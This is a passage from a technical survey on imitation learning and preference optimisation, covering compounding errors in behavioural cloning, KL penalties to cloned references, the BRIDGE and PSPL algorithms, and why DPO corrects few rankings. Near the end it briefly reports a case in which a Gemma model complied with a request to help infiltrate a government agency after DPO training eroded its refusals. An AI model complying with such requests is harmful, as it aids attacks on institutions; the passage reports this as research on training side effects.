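Foster and colleagues tested the theory by cloning trained networks on tasks of different lengths. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game BeamRider, the loss was largely the same whether a run had 50 steps or 500. In a third task, where a small language model had to close nested brackets in the right order, the loss increased with length. The researchers attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complicated policy.

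In all of these tests the clone had the same architecture as the network it copied, so in principle it could match that network exactly. No one can guarantee this when the demonstrator is a person. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that if the closest available policy still makes some mistakes, the loss can depend on H again. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports a strong dependence on length when cloning in partially observable tasks, where the policy can't see everything that matters. It suggests that a mismatch between expert and learner is a more fundamental cause of compounding than a shortage of data. Such a mismatch would also explain why the karts didn't improve with more laps, since their controller was only a linear function of the image.

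### Movements that can never match exactly

If a robot demonstrator turns a joint by 10 degrees and the clone turns it by 10.01, that counts as a disagreement. This will happen on practically every run, so the probability ρ is close to 1 and the bound is useless. How well the clone does depends instead on whether these small errors grow.

A cloned policy can go wrong even when the system is stable, meaning that the effects of a small push die away exponentially fast, and the demonstrator acts smoothly and predictably. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025), there are tasks of this kind on which the errors of any smooth, predictable clone, when it acts on its own, exceed its errors on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with H, the number of steps in the task.

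The proof uses two systems that the demonstrations don't distinguish. Each has its own expert, whose corrections would destabilise the other system. A clone that did nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor imitation. A clone that imitates well has to make corrections, and in one of the systems these make small errors grow. In simulations of one such system, doing nothing eventually outperformed every trained policy.

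Foster and colleagues' walking task also had continuous movements but showed no such growth, so these constructions describe the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues also list several ways to avoid it. Simple cloning works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. More complicated policies can also work, including those that commit to several movements at a time, which roboticists call action chunking.

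*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives rates for this error growth. Over H steps, errors can grow as 2^H without chunks, while the worst-case growth with chunks of k movements is about (k + 1)^(H/k). For 16 steps and chunks of eight, that is a factor of 81 instead of 65,536. A policy that chooses each movement from an earlier situation instead of the current one gets exactly the same reduction.

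Compounding only partly explains why chunks help, though. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that it played a significant part only with the smallest dataset, of 100 demonstrations. With larger datasets, the best chunk length depended more on whether the expert acted on the current situation alone or also on what had happened before.

### Copying the demonstrators' mistakes

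A faithful clone copies the demonstrator's mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study whether a learner could recover what the demonstrator would have done without those mistakes. In their model, the demonstrator follows a good policy at each step with probability 1 − η, and otherwise noise determines its action.

When a learner has only demonstrations, the number it needs can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − η)^H, even if η and the kind of noise are known in advance. Here η is the chance of a slip at each step and H is the number of steps, so (1 − η)^H is the share of demonstrations with no slips. If a writer slips on 1% of tokens, only about one in 150 of their 500-token answers has no slips.

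An accurate clone of that writer also produces a clean answer about once in 150 tries. By the rule from the previous section, clean answers would need a reward advantage of about 5β to become as likely as all the flawed ones together. Preference optimisation can supply that, since a comparison shows which of two answers is better and a demonstration doesn't. But judges have to see some clean answers first. (An action that the clone never takes at all needs a different remedy.)

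Sriraman and colleagues also tested a method in which the learner writes and the noisy expert suggests a token at each point. In theory, this removes the exponential growth. Their first task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7, showing each step. At each token, the expert had a 20% chance of making its first error, and it wrote nonsense from then on. A clone learned nothing from this expert, even after more than a million expert interactions, while their method reached perfect accuracy. With a flawless expert, the clone learned fastest.

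Their second test used grade-school mathematics problems, with a 1-billion-parameter model as the expert and a smaller one as the learner. They made the expert noisy by raising its sampling temperature, which flattens its probabilities, until it got no answers right, and neither did the clone. One version of their method still learned to solve some problems, because the expert's probabilities contained information that its samples didn't show.

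Few developers would knowingly clone an expert with such extreme noise. But the problem matters in practice for long answers, because even a small error rate per token leaves very few error-free answers to copy.

### False certainty away from the data

A reference policy must supply sensible probabilities as well as sensible actions. The earlier discussion of Rudner and colleagues described how neural clones of continuous control become almost certain of their actions in unfamiliar situations, and how this inflates the KL penalty. Suppose the new policy and the clone both choose a movement from a normal distribution. Let d be the distance between their means, σ_new the new policy's standard deviation, or spread, and σ_ref the clone's. Then

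KL(new || clone) = log(σ_ref/σ_new) + (σ_new² + d²) / (2σ_ref²) − 1/2.

If the means are 1 apart and both spreads are 0.5, the KL is 0 + 1.25/0.5 − 0.5, or 2.0 nats. If the clone's spread is 0.05, the KL becomes −2.3 + 1.25/0.005 − 0.5, or about 247 nats. Narrowing the new policy's spread to 0.05 as well only reduces the KL to 200 nats, because most of the penalty comes from the distance between the means.

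The penalty's gradient also grows rapidly as the clone's spread, σ_ref, shrinks. At distance d from the clone's mean, the gradient has size β d/σ_ref² and pushes the policy back toward that mean. At a distance of 1, this is 4β when the spread is 0.5 and 400β when it is 0.05. A reward signal of ordinary size has little influence against a gradient that large.

Rudner and colleagues trace the false certainty to the cloning objective, which trains the network to match the movements and their variance in the demonstrated situations but doesn't constrain the variance anywhere else. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the clone's variance away from the demonstrations kept falling throughout training.

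One experiment tested how much harm this does by fixing a clone's mean movements at a level good enough for 60% of the best possible performance and varying only its variance, from 0.01 down to 0.001. As the variance shrank, the penalty and the gradients grew, and learning slowed or collapsed. Even smaller values caused numerical overflow.

The obvious fixes didn't work well. With an explicit bonus for a wider spread, the policy was still more uncertain near the demonstrations than far from them, which is backwards. Penalising large network weights didn't correct this, and averaging several networks only partly prevented the collapse. A Laplace distribution, which gives more probability to extreme movements, makes the pull grow more slowly as the spread shrinks, but policies trained with it learned nothing useful on the hand tasks.

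Their Gaussian-process clone avoids the problem because it computes each prediction from the stored demonstrations. The penalty holds the new policy close to the expert near those demonstrations but is weak further away, so the policy can explore there. With 25 demonstrations of the door task and a reward only for success, the policy reached a 90% success rate within 100,000 steps. The strongest earlier method needed four times as many steps.

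The most telling experiment gave every clone the same mean movements, which alone opened the door about 80% of the time, and varied only how each clone computed its uncertainty. With the Gaussian process's uncertainty, the trained policy succeeded nearly 100% of the time. With uncertainty from neural networks, it never exceeded 20%, far worse than the clone it was meant to improve. These networks already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, which did not prevent the failure.

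In a simulated running task, the Gaussian-process clone was as useful with one demonstration as with fifteen. But more data makes it slower. A round of training took 16 seconds instead of 12 with 1,000 data points, and 47 seconds with 15,000. The clone also worked from compact descriptions of the robot's state, and Rudner and colleagues leave camera images to future work.

### A robot study in which the anchor helped

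Four years later, a cloned neural reference did very well on a robot that sees through a camera and follows written instructions. In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) worked in simulation with OpenVLA, a large model that outputs movements as tokens. They cloned 2,000 demonstrations to make the reference policy, then trained new policies with PPO, using a reward for task progress rather than comparisons.

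Plain PPO started from a version of OpenVLA trained briefly on a few demonstrations. Two other versions started from the same place, but one added a KL penalty towards the clone and the other continued cloning on the demonstrations. A fourth used the clone only as its starting point. The table gives success rates for familiar scenes, for 15 kinds of unfamiliar scene (averaged), and for the subset of unfamiliar scenes that changed what the robot had to do physically.

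| Policy | Training steps with PPO | Familiar scenes | All unfamiliar scenes | Changed movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 0 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Plain PPO | 1 million | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| PPO started from the clone | 1 million | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| PPO with continued cloning | 1 million | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| PPO with KL penalty to the clone | 1 million | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
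| Plain PPO | 2 million | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The KL penalty roughly halved the training needed to match plain PPO's final performance. The clone was more useful as a reference than as a starting point. When PPO started from the clone, it barely improved on the clone's performance where the movements had to change. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that a network becomes harder to adapt once it has fitted the demonstrations closely.

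Several differences from Rudner and colleagues' experiments could explain why this anchor helped. One is that the penalty was KL(clone || new), the reverse of the usual order. In the Gaussian example, when the clone's spread is 0.05, reversing the order reduces the divergence from 247 to 3.8. The reversed penalty averages over the clone's actions, so it encourages the new policy to keep those actions likely without penalising it enormously for trying others.

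Representing movements as tokens also helps. OpenVLA divides each movement into bins and gives every bin a probability. With the reversed penalty, the gradient on each bin's raw score is β times the difference between the new policy's probability and the clone's. That difference can never exceed 1, however certain the clone is. However, the robot can't make movements that fall between the bins. Cao and Xie (2026) prove in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the resulting loss grows only polynomially with the length of the task if the system is stable and the bins' probabilities change only slightly when the situation changes slightly.

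The clone's guesses were also better. It succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar scenes, so a pull towards it there was often useful. The penalty's weight was 0.6 for the first 100,000 steps, then declined to zero by step 300,000, so most of the training ran without it. With a constant weight, success fell to 0.86 in familiar scenes and 0.75 in unfamiliar ones, still well above plain PPO after the same number of steps. A bounded pull and a competent clone therefore probably mattered more than the decline, although no experiment varied the order of the KL or the use of tokens separately.

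The KL penalty's small lead over continued cloning is less certain, because most results come from two training runs and some from only one. A plausible reason for the lead is that continued cloning trains the new policy only on situations the demonstrators visited, while the penalty pulls it toward the clone in the situations it reaches itself. DAgger also trains a policy on the situations it reaches, but with an expert in place of the clone.

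## How many comparisons do demonstrations save?

Demonstrations and comparisons both take people's time, so a developer with a limited budget has to decide how much of each to collect. Demonstrations carry far more raw information. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, the player chose among 18 actions at every step, which gives up to about 4 bits per step, and the Beamrider demonstrations ran to 38,665 steps. A judge who picks the better of two clips supplies about one bit, and the experiments used at most 6,800 comparisons.

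Much of that information only describes the player's habits, though, and in Beamrider the demonstrations made no significant difference. They helped greatly in four of the nine games. In Q\*bert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations led to a better score than 6,800 without them. In Enduro, where the player was fairly weak, the demonstrations lowered the score. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

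A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly, and half of them worked about as well as the full set. Around 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

In Private Eye, however, comparisons seriously damaged the clone unless the researchers added some that were labelled automatically. Each of these paired a clip of the clone with a clip of the human player and counted the human's as better. Adding them made performance worse in Breakout, because the player never used the effective tactic of sending the ball behind the wall.

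### Searching near the clone

Macuglia and colleagues (ICLR 2026) provide a theory of how demonstrations reduce the number of comparisons needed. Their algorithm, BRIDGE (Bounded Regret with Imitation Data and Guided Exploration), clones the demonstrator and then uses comparisons to choose among policies close to the clone.

BRIDGE first trains the clone in the usual way. It uses the same demonstrations to estimate the dynamics, meaning the probability of each next situation after each action. In a small task, this only requires counting.

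It then draws a boundary around the clone, using the Hellinger distance to measure how far apart two policies are. Each policy produces some runs more often than others. If P(τ) and Q(τ) are the probabilities of run τ under two policies, the squared distance between them is

1 − Σ √( P(τ) Q(τ) ),

with the sum running over all possible runs. The distance is 0 if the policies behave identically and 1 if they have no run in common. In the first shoe example, the clone gave the direct answer with probability 0.2 and the new policy gave it with probability 0.6. The squared distance is 1 − (√0.12 + √0.32), or 0.088, so the distance is about 0.30. If the clone never gave the direct answer, the distance would be 0.61, whereas the KL divergence would be infinite. A Hellinger boundary can therefore admit policies that do things the clone never does.

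For two deterministic policies, the squared distance is the chance that they disagree at some point in a run, which is ρ in Foster and colleagues' proof.

The policies within a certain distance of the clone form a ball, with a radius chosen so that the ball very probably contains the demonstrator's own policy. The radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so quadrupling the demonstrations halves it.

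BRIDGE then asks for comparisons. It assumes that the reward of a run is a weighted sum of known features, such as how often a robot visits each square of a grid, and that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model. In each round, it does the following:

1. It estimates the weights from the comparisons so far.
2. It discards any policy in the ball that scores worse than another by more than the remaining uncertainty.
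3. It picks the two remaining policies whose comparison promises to resolve the most uncertainty. These tend to differ in features that earlier comparisons have barely tested, or to visit situations where the estimated dynamics are unreliable.
4. It runs each policy once and asks the judge which run was better.

After the last round, it returns the policy with the highest estimated score.

BRIDGE uses the clone as a reference policy differently from methods with a KL penalty. Under a KL penalty, the learned policy can move far from the clone if the reward is large enough. BRIDGE does not penalise movement within a ball around the clone, but it excludes every policy outside the ball, however much the judges would prefer it.

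### What the theory promises

The theory measures success by regret, which is the reward lost while learning. Let s(π) be the expected score of policy π, π* the best policy, and π₁ and π₂ the two policies that the learner runs in a given round. The regret after T rounds is

R = Σ [ s(π*) − ( s(π₁) + s(π₂) ) / 2 ].

Each round uses one comparison, so T is also the number of comparisons. Macuglia and colleagues prove that, with high probability, BRIDGE's regret is at most of the order

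√T · √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n · γ_min),

leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors. Here γ_min describes the demonstrator's rarest behaviour. Take every situation and action that ever occur together at a given step of the demonstrator's runs, and γ_min is the probability of the least common combination. The product n · γ_min is then roughly the number of times this combination appears in the demonstrations.

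Suppose T is 10,000 and γ_min is 0.01. With 100 demonstrations, the two terms are about 215 and 100, for a total of 315. With 10,000 demonstrations, they are 83 and 10, for a total of 93.

A total loss of 93 over 10,000 rounds is an average of 0.0093 per round. With only 100 demonstrations, the formula requires about 159,000 comparisons to bring the average that low. By this measure, collecting 100 times as many demonstrations reduces the number of comparisons needed by a factor of 16.

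The full theorem in the paper's appendix is less favourable. Inside the logarithm, the main formula has T/n, and the full version adds a term that grows as T/√(n · γ_min). The full version also has another term proportional to √T / n^(1/4). With all the other factors set to 1, the total falls only from about 435 to 283, and the saving in comparisons shrinks from a factor of 16 to about 2.5. Both versions are upper bounds with unknown constants, so neither factor predicts the actual saving, but the gap between them is a reason not to use the main formula to state how many comparisons a demonstration saves.

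A learner can also have low regret without finding the best policy quickly. Policies in a small ball behave much alike, so running a worse one adds little regret, but judges also find it hard to tell them apart. If two policies' scores differ by 0.06, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that judges will pick the better one only 51.5% of the time. With very many demonstrations, the regret approaches zero because the clone already matches the demonstrator, so comparisons can improve it by almost nothing.

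The second term grows when the demonstrator does something important only rarely. If a driver makes an emergency stop on one trip in 10,000, γ_min is at most 0.0001. Even with 10,000 demonstrations, the second term is at least 100 instead of 10. A chat assistant can face so many situations that γ_min is practically zero, so this bound is as uninformative as the one for tables.

### How BRIDGE performed

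Macuglia and colleagues tested BRIDGE on four simulated tasks.

| Task | What the policy controls | Steps per run | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarMDP | Movement among 5 places | 8 | 2 |
| Gridworld | Movement on a 4 × 4 grid | 10 | 10 |
| Reacher | A two-jointed robot arm | 50 | 20 |
| Ant | A four-legged walking robot | 100 | 30 |

Over 20 random seeds, BRIDGE had lower cumulative regret on every task than cloning alone or an earlier algorithm that learns from comparisons alone. A program used each task's true reward to judge which run was better.

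The comparison-only algorithm also benefited from the demonstrations. Reacher and Ant have infinitely many policies, so the researchers made a list of candidates by adding varying amounts of random noise to the clone's network. BRIDGE searched only the candidates whose average features were close to the clone's, while the comparison-only algorithm searched the whole list. This closeness test replaced the Hellinger distance. On the grid, BRIDGE kept fewer than 50 policies, and the comparison-only algorithm searched those plus enough random ones to make 1,000. The experiments therefore show the value of searching near the clone, and a comparison-only algorithm with no access to demonstrations would probably have done worse.

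BRIDGE's performance depended heavily on the radius. In Reacher, a large radius excluded few candidate policies, and BRIDGE performed much like the comparison-only algorithm. Shrinking the radius lowered regret until the ball no longer contained the best policies, and then regret rose again.

In another experiment on the grid, the researchers tested how demonstrators' mistakes affect the ball. They replaced some of the expert's recorded actions with random ones and measured the percentage of policies that stayed inside the ball.

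| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 40 | 58.5 | 80.4 | 95.3 |
| 80 | 28.9 | 66.3 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 65.6 | 95.4 |

With clean data, 1,000 demonstrations eliminated 92% of the policies. When a fifth of the actions were random, the same number eliminated less than 5%, so the judges had to eliminate nearly all the policies themselves.

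The theorem's radius would have eliminated nothing in this experiment. For 1,000 demonstrations on this grid, its formula gives a radius of more than 30 at any confidence level, and Hellinger distance cannot exceed 1. The experiments must have used a much smaller radius, for which the theorem doesn't guarantee that the ball contains the demonstrator. In practice, someone has to tune the radius with little guidance from the theory.

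BRIDGE also depends on good features. Reacher penalises harsh movements according to the square of the force applied, but the standard features recorded only average positions, speeds and forces. Two policies can have the same averages but differ in harshness, and BRIDGE can't learn to prefer the gentler one however many comparisons it collects. Features designed to match the true reward made learning much faster, but someone who knows the true reward well enough to design them may not need comparisons.

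### When the best policy lies outside the ball

The proof assumes that the demonstrator is the best policy available, so comparisons are only needed to correct the errors that cloning introduces. Developers of language models, however, usually hope to surpass the demonstrators.

Suppose a delivery robot's demonstrator is perfect except at one junction, where it always turns left although turning right would be better. If a quarter of the runs reach the junction, the squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator to the best policy is 0.25, so the distance is 0.5. With few demonstrations, the ball around the clone is large enough to include the best policy, and comparisons can find it. As demonstrations accumulate, the clone comes to match the demonstrator and the ball's radius falls below 0.5. The ball then excludes the best policy, so no number of comparisons can correct the mistake.

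The regret then grows in proportion to T instead of √T. If turning right would raise the average reward by 0.05 per run, the robot loses at least 0.05 in every round, or at least 500 over 10,000 rounds, compared with the bound of 315 for 100 demonstrations.

As demonstrations are added, the mistakes that affect the most runs, which are the ones developers most want to correct, become permanent first. If only one run in 100 reached the junction, the best policy would be at a distance of 0.1, and it would take 25 times as many demonstrations to shrink the ball that far.

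In the grid experiment, random slips left the ball too large to save many comparisons, but it still contained good policies. A demonstrator who makes the same mistake every time instead produces a small ball in the wrong place. Enduro may be a milder case of this, since all the trained policies there played better than the human and imitating the human held them back.

### Learning from a demonstrator who isn't the best

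A demonstrator can be useful without being the best if the learner can see the actual rewards. In *Policy Finetuning*, Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021) studied a learner that has a reference policy and receives a reward for each step. The learner's success depends on C*, which compares how often the best policy and the reference reach a given situation and take a given action there. C* is the best policy's frequency divided by the reference's, for the situation and action where that ratio is largest. It is 1 if the reference is the best policy, and infinite if the best policy does something the reference never does.

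One of their methods simply runs the reference many times and computes a better policy from the results. Xie and colleagues show that it comes within ε of the best possible reward after about H³ S C* / ε² runs, where H is the number of steps and S the number of situations. *Policy Finetuning* also proves that, in the worst case, every method needs at least about

H³ S min(C*, A) / ε²

runs, where A is the number of actions. With four actions and a C* of 2, a reference can halve the number of runs needed. If C* is 10, the reference is no help in the worst case, and the learner might as well start from scratch. *Policy Finetuning* notes the surprising consequence that a clever mixture of the two approaches can't beat the better one by more than a constant factor.

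A reference with C* below A reduces the number of runs, so Macuglia and colleagues overstate this result by saying that pre-training on non-expert data brings no statistical improvement when rewards are known. Xie and colleagues also give a mixed method that beats both simple approaches when the reference covers the best policy's behaviour only up to a certain step.

A similar condition appears when comparisons replace rewards. Pace and Schölkopf (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a model of the environment from recorded runs, then ask judges to compare runs simulated in it. Their bound on the data needed depends on how well the recordings cover the best policy. For methods like these, a mediocre demonstrator who sometimes turns right at the junction can be more useful than a skilled one who never does.

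### Using demonstrations without cloning them

Demonstrations can also save comparisons without being cloned. Rahtz, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design*, built a system for teaching a simulated spacecraft to land in the game Lunar Lander. The craft is hard to steer by hand, so they first trained four simpler policies, such as one that steadies the craft and one that moves it left. At each point, the system showed a person what each policy would do next, and the person picked the best option.

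Each choice added a piece to a demonstration and also supplied several comparisons, because it ranked the chosen option above each of the others. Rahtz and colleagues trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used it to train a policy. After eight demonstrated landings, which took about 15 minutes of human time, the policy landed successfully in more than 90% of attempts. Preparing the four simpler policies had taken about an hour. With the same 15 minutes of human time, ordinary preference learning, which compares clips of the policy's own behaviour, succeeded in only one of three runs. In the other two, the craft learned to hover, so the judge never saw the landings that would have taught the policy more.

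The researchers were surprised to find that adding behavioural cloning made the policy worse than learning from the comparisons alone. They had combined the two objectives throughout training, and they suggest cloning first and using comparisons afterwards. The result therefore doesn't count against the usual two-stage recipe. It does suggest that demonstrations help partly by showing judges behaviour worth comparing, and that a system can get this benefit without keeping the policy close to the demonstrator.

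### Allowing for imperfect judges

BRIDGE assumes that judges know the true goal and make only random errors. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, study a judge who may be careless and may also misunderstand the goal. Their learner starts with recorded comparisons from this judge instead of demonstrations, then collects new comparisons.

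Posterior sampling for preference learning (PSPL) keeps a probability distribution over the possible reward weights and dynamics. The recorded comparisons shape this distribution before any new ones arrive. In each round, PSPL draws two guesses from the distribution, works out the best policy for each and runs both policies, and the judge compares them. The more uncertainty the data leave, the more the two guesses tend to differ, and the comparison helps to decide between them.

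In principle, this is a less restrictive way to use earlier data than BRIDGE's ball. The recorded comparisons make some policies look unpromising, but new comparisons can outweigh them, whereas BRIDGE permanently excludes any policy outside its ball.

Exact updating is too hard in practice, so the working version refits the model for each guess, leaving out a random selection of comparisons. On two simulated control tasks, it had lower regret than two earlier preference methods, although one of those methods started without the recorded comparisons. More recorded comparisons helped even when the judge was mediocre, and a better-informed or more careful judge reduced regret further.

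The theory behind PSPL looks too optimistic about such judges. Its bound on the final policy's shortfall shrinks exponentially as recorded comparisons accumulate, even if the judge doesn't improve. This would be plausible if judges were only careless, because random errors average out. But a judge who misunderstands the goal keeps making the same mistake, and more data from that judge can't reveal it.

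PSPL also requires advance estimates of how careless and how misinformed the judge is. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that PSPL performed worse as these estimates moved further from the truth, but still beat the earlier methods. BRIDGE has no setting for the demonstrator's competence. A developer could widen the ball for a demonstrator they trust less, but would need other evidence, such as comparisons between the demonstrator's runs and other people's, to decide how much to widen it.

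## How far can a fixed set of comparisons move a cloned policy?

BRIDGE and PSPL choose each new comparison based on earlier ones. Many language model developers instead train with DPO on a fixed set of comparisons. How far DPO moves the clone depends on how strongly the clone favours the worse response in each pair, and on which responses the set contains.

### What perfect training would achieve

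Suppose a share α of raters prefer response w to response l. Under the Bradley–Terry model, w's reward is then higher by log( α/(1 − α) ). Putting this difference into the formula for the best policy gives a result that Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, use to work out what ideal training would do:

π*(w) / π*(l) = π_ref(w) / π_ref(l) × ( α/(1 − α) )^(1/β).

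The new odds of the better response are the clone's odds multiplied by the raters' odds, with the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. The formula holds for DPO and for reinforcement learning on a reward model if training reaches the optimum.

Suppose the clone gives the worse of two responses 100 times as often as the better one, and 80% of raters prefer the better one. The raters' odds are then 4 to 1 in favour of the better response.

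| β | Factor, 4^(1/β) | New odds of the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 to 25 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 1 to 6 |
| 0.3 | 102 | about even |
| 0.1 | about 1 million | 10,000 to 1 |

At β = 1 the policy still favours the worse response, and it favours the better one only when β is below about 0.30. If raters are more evenly split, β must be smaller. If only 55% of them preferred the better response, the policy would still favour the worse one by 13 to 1 at β = 0.1.

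### Why real training stops short

At β = 0.1, a common setting, the formula implies that DPO should correct most of the clone's rankings, but in practice it corrects few of them.

The DPO loss on every pair starts at 0.693, regardless of how likely the clone makes each response. Let c be the natural logarithm of the clone's probability for the worse response divided by its probability for the better one. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on it has fallen to −log σ(βc). If the clone makes the worse response 100 times as likely as the better one, c is 4.6, and at β = 0.1 the loss must fall to about 0.489. If c is 50, the loss must fall to about 0.007 at the same β.

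Long responses can easily produce a c as large as 50. If the preferred response is 50 tokens longer than the other and each extra token has a log-probability of −1, those tokens alone make c equal to 50. The pairs that Chen and colleagues identified as hardest to learn were substantially longer than the easy ones.

The training signal also fades long before the policy favours the better response in such a pair, because DPO gives little weight to preferences it already predicts well. When the loss nears 0.007, the pair's weight is little more than 1% of its starting value, although the policy still gives the worse response more probability.

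Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) report in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* that, for a single pair under idealised training, the log-odds grow only with the logarithm of training time. At β = 0.1, their equation implies that overcoming a c of 50 takes about 146 times as long as overcoming a c of 4.6. Real runs train on many pairs at once, which can speed up or slow down progress on any one pair.

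With only one label per pair, as in most datasets, the raters' odds are infinite and the optimum ranks every pair correctly. But developers stop training when the loss on held-out pairs starts to rise, which happens far from that optimum. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on human-labelled dialogues and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. When Pythia's held-out loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly. The training loss had fallen mainly because the policy widened its margin on pairs it already ranked correctly.

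*FocalPO* (2025) responds to this finding by giving more weight to correctly ranked pairs and less to incorrectly ranked ones. This may use training time better, but it leaves some of the clone's worst errors uncorrected.

### Ranking accuracy and quality

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the other. Chen and colleagues found that published models trained on preferences scored below 60% on most of the common datasets they tried. One dataset had several raters per pair, which let them also estimate the accuracy that perfect training would have reached. The table gives the median of these estimates over a range of β.

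| Model | Accuracy per token | Ideal per token | Accuracy on whole responses | Ideal on whole responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The gaps range from 19 to 59 percentage points. The accuracies on whole responses are below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because judges tend to prefer longer responses and every extra token lowers a response's probability. Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes much of this effect, but no model generates text according to that average.

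Ranking accuracy is a poor measure of quality, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend it as one, so these figures are less damning than they look. Even a perfectly trained policy can give a better answer less often than a worse one, as in the earlier shoe example, and ranking accuracy would count that as an error. Many pairs also consist of two responses that the policy would almost never write, so their order has little effect on what users see. And a model could learn to rank responses well while writing badly.

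A more direct measure is the win rate, the share of a model's own answers that a judge prefers to another model's. Chen and colleagues tracked both ranking accuracy and win rate while training Pythia 2.8B, with GPT-4 as the judge. Both rose while the model stayed near the reference, but as it moved further away, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The loss on held-out pairs was still improving as the win rate fell, so a developer who watched only that loss would have trained for too long.

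Newer models can also get better at ranking responses without producing better answers. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) reports that every method it tested on ranked lists of responses improved how Qwen, Llama and Gemma models ordered them. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained with one of these methods, a version of DPO for ranked lists, gave answers that beat the original model's only 48.6% of the time, compared with 68.9% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

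### When preferred responses become less likely

DPO's loss depends on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example of this, with GPT-2 Medium trained on 100 pairs of dialogue responses.

| Passes over the data | Log-probability of preferred response | Log-probability of rejected response | Gap |
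|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

After a thousand passes, the preferred responses were typically about 10²⁶ times less likely than at the start. That is far more passes than anyone would normally use, but their likelihood had already fallen a lot after 100, and it also falls in shorter runs. In the main experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first pass became even less likely in each of the next three.

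The likelihood of preferred responses doesn't always fall below its level under the reference policy. In a vision-language model that *ACPO* (2026) examines, the implicit reward of preferred responses rose, then declined to about 2, while that of rejected responses fell to −25. Because their implicit reward stayed positive, the preferred responses were still more likely than under the reference, but nearly all of the gap between the two rewards came from making the rejected responses less likely.

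Any probability the two responses lose goes to other responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that in a small Pythia model it concentrated on outputs that were already very likely. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples, from earlier work by Razin and colleagues, of how this shift can be harmful. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". In the other example, a version of Gemma initially refused a request for help infiltrating a government agency, but complied after DPO training because probability had moved away from refusals in general.

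The same shift can be what a developer wants. Suppose a clone gives three answers equally often, containing zero, one and two useful details, and the comparisons include only the first two answers. A policy that learns to favour detail might multiply the odds of an answer by 7.4 for each extra useful detail. The probabilities would then be about 2%, 12% and 87%. Both answers in the data become less likely, and the best answer, which no judge saw, becomes much more likely.

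*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with 100 artificial responses described by 16 shared features. The comparisons covered only half of the responses and left out the best one. Both DPO and an online method made the preferred responses less likely and the best response more likely. A second test used 500 responses with no shared features, so learning about one response gave no information about another. DPO still moved probability to responses outside the data, but had no basis for choosing good ones.

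Falling likelihood alone doesn't show whether training is going well. That depends on whether the policy generalises correctly from the pairs it has, which depends partly on how often each kind of pair appears. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) demonstrates this with three responses worth 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single parameter, set up so that making the first response more likely makes the second less likely. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO raised the expected reward from 1 to 1.17. When 50 of the 60 comparisons were between the first and third responses, it favoured the first response, made the second, which was the best, the least likely, and lowered the expected reward to 0.895. Large networks are much more flexible, but they can't fit every response independently either.

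### Global and local coverage

Offline and online training also differ in theory because of the responses missing from the data. Song and colleagues analyse this difference using density-ratio coverage, a bound on how many times more likely any response can be under a new policy than under the reference.

Global coverage requires one bound, C, to hold for every possible policy. One possible policy always gives the clone's rarest response, so C must be at least 1 divided by that response's probability. If the clone gives its rarest response once in 100 samples, C is at least 100. If the clone never gives some response, no finite C exists. For a language model, C is usually finite but very large, since a 100-token response with a probability of 0.5 per token makes C larger than 10³⁰.

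Local coverage requires a bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. This bound is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller.

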